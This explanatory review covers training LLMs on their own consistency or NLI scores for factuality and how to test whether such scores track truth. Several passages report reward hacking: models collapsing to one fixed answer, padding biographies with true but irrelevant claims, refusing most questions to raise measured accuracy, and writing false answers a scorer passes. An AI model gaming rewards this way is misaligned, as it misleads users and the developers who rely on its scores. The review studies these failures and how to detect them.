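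If the scores come only from the model, no step introduces a fact that could show "Sydney" is wrong. Training on other questions can sometimes change the answer indirectly, and this matters for mathematics.

### Three pipelines for factual text

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of training a model to be more factual, one that uses outside evidence and one that does not. In both, GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims, the answer's score is the average of its claims' scores, and DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

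The reference-based version scores claims with FActScore, which measures the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. A small Llama model trained for fact-checking performs NLI, with Wikipedia text as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. This version is not self-alignment, because Wikipedia supplies the facts.

The confidence-based version scores each claim by how consistently Llama 1 answers a question about it, without using NLI or outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. The program groups matching answers, either by comparing their words or by asking GPT-3.5 whether they mean the same thing. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. Surprisingly, comparing words mostly led to better training results than asking GPT-3.5.

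As described, this score doesn't depend on what the claim says. If 18 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim in a biography that Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist gets 0.9, and so would the claim that he is a flautist. The score therefore rewards a model for writing about subjects on which its answers are stable, whether or not it writes the stable answer.

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead used the model to score its own claims. GPT-3.5 again extracts claims and turns them into questions. The model then receives each question with the claim as a proposed answer, and the claim's score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Answers with the highest average scores become the preferred ones.

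The untrained judge was overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on questions with known answers. The model answered about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and a set of multiple-choice tests. An NLI model marked an answer as correct if that answer and the approved one entailed each other, and the judge learned to predict those marks. This stage uses approved answers, although the paper describes the method as needing no external knowledge.

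*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler scoring. The model writes 30 answers to each question, and a program treats every sentence as one fact. The program groups similar sentences with the help of a sentence embedder, which converts sentences into lists of numbers. An answer gains a point for each sentence that recurs in enough of the answers and loses a point for each one that does not. DPO then trains the model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question.

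This pipeline uses no NLI, outside facts or larger model. Its weakness is that similar sentences can disagree. "She was born in 1951" and "She was born in 1957" could easily fall into the same group and each earn a point.

### How much the three pipelines gained

All three studies used FActScore to check biographies. The figures below give the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. They are not comparable between studies because the prompts and settings differed.

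| Training signal | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Wikipedia support | Llama 2 7B | 70.1% | 89.5% |
| Tian and colleagues, stable answers | Llama 2 7B | 70.1% | 84.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, untrained self-judgement | Llama 2 7B | 40.5% | 42.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained self-judgement | Llama 2 7B | 40.5% | 46.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, recurring sentences | Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 58.0% |
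| Chen and colleagues, recurring sentences | Phi-3 mini | 42.9% | 51.8% |

Checking against Wikipedia is an independent test of the self-generated signals, because Wikipedia played no part in the scores that chose the preferred answers. It is weaker evidence for the first row, where the same measure served as both reward and test. Tian and colleagues therefore also had people check text from Llama 1, and the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. They did not repeat the human check for the confidence-based version.

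The stable-answer signal reduced errors mainly by removing claims. Llama 2's errors per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.1, but its correct claims also fell, from 12.2 to 11.3. Training on whether Wikipedia supported the claims reduced errors by about the same amount and raised correct claims to 17.1. On medical questions, the stable-answer signal raised Llama 1's accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 64.2%.

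Zhang and colleagues also tried the stable-answer method, with far fewer training prompts. It raised Llama 2's FActScore by only 2.2 points and increased the number of errors per biography. The large gain in the first study may therefore depend on its set-up.

Their own results suggest that much of the benefit came from the approved answers used to train the judge. Before that training, the judge hardly distinguished right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Its AUROC was 0.51 there, where guessing gives 0.50, and 0.80 on a test of common sense. Training raised these to 0.59 and 0.85.

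When Llama 2 trained on the untrained judge's scores, its accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose from 28.9% to 43.2%. But when it wrote its own answers, the share judged truthful fell from 50.4% to 44.5%. With the trained judge's scores, that share rose to 55.1%. A variant that preferred the largest group of answers with the same meaning, which is close to rewarding low semantic entropy, lowered the share to 44.4%. The answers also became more informative, so the share may have fallen partly because the model declined fewer questions.

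Self-judgement can also make a model say less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested it as a baseline on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a test of long answers, precision rose from 68.5% to 71.8%, but recall, the share of the expected number of facts that an answer supplies, fell from 61.4% to 23.2%. Their own reward raised precision to 70.4% and recall to 77.6%. They call this reward "retrieval-free" because it needs no searches during training, but they built it beforehand by checking the model's claims against Wikipedia. They acknowledge that relying on the original model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and offer the Wikipedia checks as a partial remedy.

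Chen and colleagues tested a second round of the loop with Phi-3 mini:

| Stage | Consistency score | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −5.61 | 42.9% |
| After one round | 1.27 | 51.8% |
| After two rounds | 2.30 | 48.2% |

In the second round, the model's answers were more consistent with one another but less accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted the training questions after 25 passes through them. A developer who chose between the two rounds by consistency score alone would have kept the less accurate model.

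### Rewarding the majority answer

The effects of longer training are easier to see in mathematics, because the answers are short and a program can check them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on its own majority answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and received a reward for those whose final answer matched the most common one.

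Peak accuracy on new competition problems was about double the original model's. On two of the three training sets, the peak matched the accuracy reached by training on the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving for a model trained on the correct answers. The reward jumped at about the time accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

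Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives one fixed answer to every question earns the maximum. Training should eventually produce this behavior if it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), after 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to two unrelated problems and earned full reward for both. One problem asked for the mass of sugar in a solution. The model's working reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0.

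He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with five rewards: one for majority answers and four based on the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. All five improved accuracy and later reduced it, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The way the models failed depended on the reward:

- With the majority reward, accuracy declined gradually.
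- A reward for the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- Rewards for low average token entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

A model has low token entropy when its next word is predictable, and low semantic entropy when its answers agree in meaning. Another method, EMPO, comes closer to rewarding low semantic entropy because it rewards each answer by the share of samples that mean the same thing. In the Australian example, "Sydney" would earn 0.8 and the true answer, "Canberra", would earn 0.2, however each was worded. He et al. list EMPO but did not test it.

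To see what happened to individual answers, He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using a low-entropy reward. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Several other experiments had similar results. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster when training used majority labels than when it used correct ones, without a matching rise in accuracy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance peaked early and then fell sharply, especially on harder questions. Its own method, which also compares answers to a reworded version of each question, was more stable. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), lists further safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct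 answers start to vanish from the samples, but notes that such rewards still depend on the model's own answers.

### Why wrong majority labels often do little harm

Early in training, wrong majority labels often do less damage than they would if training only strengthened each of the model's initial preferences. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training combines the updates from many questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

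The errors in the labels can therefore cancel out. Suppose 77 of the 256 questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each wrong label pushes the parameters with a strength of 1. The combined strength of these pushes is about $\sqrt{77}$, or 9, if their directions are unrelated, and 77 if they all point the same way. Correct labels share a direction, so their effect grows faster than that of unrelated errors.

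Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. On average, updates from majority labels pointed the same way as updates from correct answers. In one batch, the combined update pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority label was wrong. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by one rule for all questions destroyed it.

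This helps explain how training can make a model's majority answers more accurate, which should be impossible under the simple picture of the loop. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training raised that accuracy from 66.4% to 85.2% on 500 mathematics problems. Learning from some problems must have corrected the model's majority answers on others. In a small experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on six problems that it mostly got wrong likewise began to solve two problems outside the training set.

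Factual knowledge is less likely to transfer in this way. A model can learn to check its algebra on one problem and use the habit on another, but naming the capital of Canada correctly doesn't help it name the capital of Australia. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions, though their experiments covered only mathematics. Even in mathematics, training on correct answers eventually led to better results than training on majority labels.

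Shared parameters may also help explain the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that training on one problem affects the answers to others, which can drive the model towards collapse. It cites evidence that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more led models to exploit the reward. Its theory ranks training runs by risk of collapse, but is no better at predicting whether a particular run will collapse than assuming that every run will.

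### An independent test of five methods

Most of the studies of factual text above tested methods they had introduced themselves. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced five other methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Only one of the five, FAITH, uses self-consistency, so the study is more informative about factuality rewards in general than about self-alignment.

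| Method | What the training signal measures | Outside evidence | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Share of claims that retrieved text supports | Yes | No |
| FactAlign | Support for claims, for whole answers and single sentences | Yes | No |
| KnowRL | Match with an approved answer, and support for the model's reasoning | Yes | No |
| FactGRPO | Number and share of claims that retrieved text supports | Yes | No |
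| FAITH | Agreement and semantic entropy among samples, and match with an approved answer | Approved answers | Yes |

FAITH uses agreement to estimate whether the model knows an answer. It adds that estimate to the prompt and uses it to adjust the reward. FLAME and FactAlign train on answers scored in advance, while the other three use reinforcement learning.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method's published results and could not fully reproduce any of them. They confirmed FLAME's gain in factuality, but not the claim that it came without a loss of helpfulness. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points above its original, but a version retrained without some of the data scored 2.6 points below its own baseline. FAITH's last training stage added 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 in the original paper.

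KnowRL shows that a model's accuracy can rise even as it gives fewer correct answers. On 500 questions, the released model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If a model is right with probability $p$, answering scores $3p - 1$ points on average, which is less than the reward for refusing whenever $p$ is below two-thirds.

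Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results on the same tests. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA require short answers. For biographies, a language model extracted the claims, compared them with web search results and removed irrelevant ones. The F1 score combines precision with recall, which reaches its maximum when a biography has 20 supported claims.

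| Method | SimpleQA correct | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Precision, relevant claims only | F1, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
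| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.2% | 0.036 |

According to the abstract, no method significantly outperformed the original model, but the detailed results contain two exceptions, both on biographies. One is FAITH's precision, which was 37.2% compared with the original model's 28.3%. But FAITH answered requests for a biography with a few words, containing 0.4 supported claims on average, and its F1 score was by far the lowest. Its supervised training had used short answers to quiz questions, and the self-consistency stage did not bring back longer ones.

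FactGRPO's F1 score is 0.017 higher than the original model's, and this difference is also statistically significant. But it is no longer significant if full recall requires 23 supported claims instead of 20, and FactGRPO had no such gain on the other set of long answers. It also lost 18 points on TruthfulQA. The abstract's conclusion is therefore fair if "outperform" means improving factuality dependably, but it is not true of every measure.

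### Supported but irrelevant claims

FactGRPO's main reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims and $S$ the number that retrieved text supports. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.48. Adding 10 true statements about something else raises the score to 0.65. The reward also has a term for relevance, but it adds at most 0.1.

When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. An NLI model could correctly label all of the answer's general statements about garden designers as supported.

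Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and present this as evidence that the model exploited its reward. The reward clearly permits such claims, but 36% is at the low end for methods that wrote long answers, whose rates ranged from 36% to 46%. The short training run therefore doesn't show that the reward made these claims more common.

The other rewards had different side effects. KnowRL's answers to long-form prompts became long and imprecise, while FAITH's shrank to a few words. When Amatya and colleagues scored every method's answers with every method's reward, the scores were inconsistent with one another and with the test results. They conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity instead of factuality.

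Most measures of factuality in long answers have this problem, because they count a supported claim even if it is off topic. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other long answers. The true effect is probably smaller, since two human annotators who agreed with each other confirmed only 55% of the removed claims as irrelevant. Using Wikipedia instead of web search as the evidence lowered precision on biographies more, by about 20 points.

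In their reproduction, Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on one small model, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number. FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers, but here some of the answers came from an older, larger model. The results are evidence against the idea that these methods easily produce gains in a different set-up, but they don't show that the methods would fail with full training.

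### Which errors a self-generated signal can reduce

A model often has the knowledge to answer a question but still gets it wrong in some samples. Training on agreement between samples can bring out that knowledge by making the model give its usual answer more often. In this invented example, training continues until the model always gives the answer that was most frequent at the start, and training on one question doesn't affect its answers to others.

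| Questions | Right answers before | Most frequent answer at the start | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | Right | 100% |
| 250 | 40% | Right | 100% |
| 150 | 20% | Wrong | 0% |
| All 1,000 | 67% | – | 85% |

Overall accuracy rises by 18 points, which would benefit users. The second group gains the most, because its wrong answers were scattered and the right answer was still the most common. In the third group, the model used to give the right answer in one sample out of five and now never does. More training can't help with these questions, because the samples no longer contain a right answer to prefer.

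The remaining errors are also harder to find. Before training, differences between samples gave some warning about the third group. Afterwards, the samples agree on all 1,000 questions, so the semantic entropy is always zero and an agreement score can't separate the 150 wrong answers from the 850 right ones. Developers who train a model on its own consistency should therefore not use the same signal to check the result.

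Developers also can't use agreement to decide when to stop training, because agreement rises both while accuracy improves and while accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers and stopping when it peaks. That set can be much smaller than a full training set, but its answers have to come from outside the model.

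## How can one test whether a score tracks truth?

A score tracks truth if true answers reliably score higher than false answers that are otherwise similar. To check this, an evaluator needs answers that people have found to be true or false without using the score. Five tests are worth running, because a score can pass some and fail others. The AUROC is a convenient summary for most of these tests, and here it means the chance that a true answer scores higher than a false one.

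### Replace the premise

The first test is to score the same answers with the real premise, with one from an unrelated question, and with an empty one. If the AUROC is 0.80 with the real premise and stays close to that with an unrelated one, the premise contributes almost nothing, and the score must come from the answers themselves.

That result counts against any claim that the score measures support. Attestation bias could still make such a score track truth on familiar subjects.

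An unrelated passage is a safer control than an empty one, since NLI training data contains few empty premises and models may score them oddly. A stricter control uses a passage on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. If scores stay high with that passage, they reflect a match in topic.

### Compare matched true and false answers

False answers in a test set are often vaguer or longer than true ones, so a score that responds to style will appear to detect errors. The second test therefore uses pairs that differ in one fact, such as "Workers completed the tower in 1889" and "Workers completed the tower in 1899". The result counts against the score if the true version scores higher only about half the time, or if rewording that keeps the meaning changes the score as much as correcting an error does.

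Ramprasad and Wallace compared metrics' scores before and after two kinds of edits to summaries. For one, they used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source and then minimally corrected. For the other, they had GPT-4 reword summaries without changing their meaning. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully rise after the corrections. With most of the other metrics, adding a random sentence from the source to an uncorrected summary often raised its score at least as much as fixing the error did.

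### Damage a correct answer by known amounts

A graded version of this test checks whether the score keeps falling as errors accumulate. *GO FIGURE* (2020) made this one of five conditions that a factuality metric for summaries should meet. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, applied the idea to answers to questions. Their program works in four steps:

1. A language model paraphrases a correct reference answer, which gives version A0.
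2. A parser picks out factual details such as names, dates and quantities, and drops those that overlap with the question.
3. A language model ranks the remaining details by importance. The program keeps the top ones, for example the top 80%, and divides them into four groups.
4. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible errors. This gives versions A1 to A4, each with more errors than the last.

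In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776 in A1 and to August 5, 1781 in A2. By A4, the colonies' ruler has changed from Britain to Spain.

The researchers made 500 such answers from 100 questions that people had typed into Google, and scored each answer against the reference. Six language models acted as judges and gave each answer a single score. The other methods split the answer and the reference into claims and checked each claim. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, uses a language model for both steps, while a variant that uses less compute checks the claims with an NLI model. In the table, −1 would mean that the score follows the damage perfectly.

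| Method | Linear correlation with damage | Rank correlation with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models as judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge (one of the six) | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits claims, NLI model checks them | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B splits claims, NLI model checks them | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

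Scores from the claim-by-claim methods tracked the damage more closely. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts that the program leaves unchanged. Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade answers, did worst. Its scores changed much less with the damage, and it often marked down correct answers or missed errors.

The linear correlation favours methods that count claims, because the program adds errors in roughly equal steps. A judge that gives a very low mark for the first serious error would do worse on this measure, though many people would grade the same way. The rank correlation is fairer to such a judge, but the claim-by-claim methods still scored higher on it.

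A more basic problem is that a damaged answer can still be correct. The question in the example is who the United States won its independence from, and A1, A2 and A3 all still contain the correct answer, the British. A score that falls steadily across these versions measures how much of the reference remains. Gharsallah and colleagues also did not test harmless edits, and they note that a metric can track damage well and still reward empty phrases.

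### Include false presuppositions and wrong sources

The third test adds questions that assume something false, such as the one about Einstein failing mathematics. Each question needs one answer that accepts the assumption and one that corrects it. If the accepting answer scores higher, that counts against the score, though an accurate NLI model should produce this result when the question is the premise. The set also needs questions with true assumptions, because otherwise a scorer that favours every denial would pass.

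The fourth test uses sources that the evaluator knows to be wrong. Here are the possible cases for the completion date of the Eiffel Tower, which is 1889:

| Date in the source | Date in the answer | Ideal faithfulness score | Ideal truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | High | High |
| 1889 | 1899 | Low | Low |
| 1899 | 1899 | High | Low |
| 1899 | 1889 | Low | High |

A test set with only correct sources covers only the first two rows, so it can't show whether a score tracks truth or faithfulness. In the last two rows, where the source is wrong, a high score for "1899" is evidence that the score doesn't track truth, and a high score for "1889" is evidence that it doesn't track faithfulness. Developers should decide before testing which of these they want the score to measure.

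Real scorers can fall in between, as GPT-4o-mini did with the altered Wikipedia documents. Lee and colleagues found that common changes to the prompt did not stop judges from overriding a wrong reference.

### Compare with human judgements of truth

The last test compares the score with human labels on the kinds of questions the system will face. The labelers have to judge whether each answer is true, which may require looking beyond the reference answer.

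In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers only by whether they matched a reference was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. The study also examined 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked as incorrect but human annotators found correct. Language-model judges that saw only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges that had retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

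A score fails this test if it passes true answers about as often as false ones. Success on trivia questions is weak evidence that a score will work on medical advice, so a test for that use should rely on labeled medical answers.

### Filtering claims to meet a stated error rate

Developers can also use labelled answers to choose a cut-off for the score. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, does this in a way that limits how often the final answer contains an error. It splits an answer into atomic claims, deletes those that score at or below the cut-off, and merges the rest. The cut-off comes from a set of $n$ calibration questions:

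1. For each question, people or a language model label every claim in the answer as factual or not.
2. A program finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the non-factual claims from that answer.
3. It sorts these $n$ cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will accept.

With 50 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 46th-lowest cut-off. If a new question is of the same kind as those 50, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall at any of 51 positions in the order, so the chance that the 46th is high enough is at least 46/51, or 90.2%.

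The argument does not depend on the quality of the score. Even random scores would meet the target, but the cut-off would be so high that few claims survived. Meeting the target is therefore no evidence that a score tracks truth, and the number of true claims that survive is a better test.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested conformal factuality on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, with a reference text for each. "Factual" mostly meant that the reference supported the claim, so the guarantee concerns faithfulness to the reference. GPT-5 nano labelled the claims. On 200 of them, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time, which makes the labels a weak basis for a guarantee of 90% or 95%.

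On biographies, an NLI model that compared each claim with the whole reference did at least as well as language models asked to rate the claim. On mathematics, the language models kept more of the true claims and left fewer answers empty. Larger language models were not consistently better scorers. The paper reports that the NLI model uses over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, but its own estimates give about 29 times less.

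The guarantee fails when new answers differ from the calibration answers. When the researchers calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers by Qwen3-4B, the share of answers free of unsupported claims could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Some entailment scorers still met the target but kept few true claims, and they did less well when Llama 3.2 3B replaced Qwen.

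Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also broke the guarantee. Adding a high enough share of similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but left many more answers empty.

An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no errors. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 30 of the other 40 contain only supported claims. The official figure is 90%, but 25% of the non-empty answers contain unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers are non-empty, how many of those are free of errors, and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

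### Combining several signals

A developer with labelled answers can also train a small model to combine several scores. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati tried this in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022), on 16 datasets in which each question came with a passage. They combined the entailment score, the contradiction score and the answering model's confidence, using 100 labelled examples to set the weights. The table gives averages for the 20% of answers that each combination ranked highest.

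| Signals | Accuracy, multiple choice | F1, answers taken from a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 93.5% | 67.6 |
| Confidence | 97.5% | 72.8 |
| Confidence and entailment | 95.4% | 75.0 |
| Confidence and contradiction | 97.6% | 74.2 |
| All three | 95.4% | 75.0 |

Combining confidence with both NLI scores worked better than using entailment alone, but most of the improvement came from confidence. When the system had to choose an option for every multiple-choice question, adding the NLI scores to confidence raised accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.6%.

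More recently, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) found larger gains in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, though they used no source passages for scoring. They combined measures of agreement between sampled answers, some based on NLI, with token probabilities and the model's judgement of its own answer. They tested two Gemini 2.5 models and two versions of GPT-4o on mathematics, factual questions, reading, code and long answers.

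The best combination beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 cases, often with only 100 to 200 labelled answers. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of mathematics problems, but did not improve for GPT-4o mini on the factual questions in SimpleQA. Combining several token-probability measures from a single answer helped little, probably because the measures are too similar.

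A combination of signals trained on one dataset still beat the best single signal on a related dataset in 23 of 28 cases. Chauhan and colleagues did not test whether a combination trained on mathematics works on factual questions, or whether one trained on GPT-4o works on Gemini. All the signals come from the answering model, so if that model repeats a misconception with full confidence, the combination will probably rate it as correct too.

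### When the pass rate rises and truth does not

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 700 of the answers are true. A scorer passes 90% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones, so 630 true answers and 120 false ones pass. The pass rate is 75%, and 84% of the passing answers are true.

The developer then trains the model to raise the pass rate. Afterwards, 700 of the 1,000 answers are still true, but the model has learned to write false answers in a form the scorer passes. Now 630 of the 700 true answers and 270 of the 300 false ones pass, so the pass rate has risen to 90%. Only 70% of the passing answers are true, the same share as among all 1,000, so passing is no longer evidence that an answer is true.

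It might seem that the developer could correct for the scorer's mistakes. If $t$ is the share of answers that are true, $a$ the pass rate for true answers and $b$ the pass rate for false ones, the overall pass rate is $p = ta + (1-t)b$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, with $a$ and $b$ estimated from answers that people have labelled. Before training, it gives $(0.75 - 0.40)/(0.90 - 0.40) = 0.70$, which is right. After training, the old values of $a$ and $b$ give $(0.90 - 0.40)/(0.90 - 0.40) = 1$. This would mean that every answer is true, which is a worse estimate than the uncorrected 0.90. With the new value of $b$, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

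The correction works only if the scorer's error rates stay the same, and they can differ a lot between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the language model Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with the same error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero.

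The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The difference between its pass rates for right and wrong answers, $a - b$, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. A different correction, using separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models.

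Fiedler compared two separate models, but the same problem can arise between two versions of one model. Training on a score rewards answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly, so a developer should expect $b$ to change and should label new answers after training.

### Measuring truth during training

During training, the developer should regularly test the model on questions that it has not trained on and that have known answers. The model may have memorised what earns a reward on the training questions. Known answers are necessary because a false answer that passes the entailment check earns the same reward as a true one that passes.

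Grading these test answers with the reward scorer would repeat its mistakes, which is the circularity problem in RLearner-LLM. Short answers can often be graded against a checked reference, but longer ones need people or a different kind of scorer, because two NLI models trained on the same data may well overrate the same sentences.

The developer should then plot the share of true answers and the reward on the same chart throughout training. In the example above, suppose that halfway through training 76% of answers were true and 82% passed. Someone who compared only the start and the end would see 70% true both times and conclude that training had achieved nothing. The chart would show that stopping halfway would have gained six percentage points of true answers, and that the reward kept rising while those points were lost.

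Small movements on such a chart may be noise. With 500 test questions and 70% of the answers true, the margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points. Choosing the version with the highest result also makes that result slightly too high, so the final figure should come from questions not used to make that choice. The figure should be the number of true answers divided by the total number of questions, because otherwise a model could raise it by declining the hard ones.
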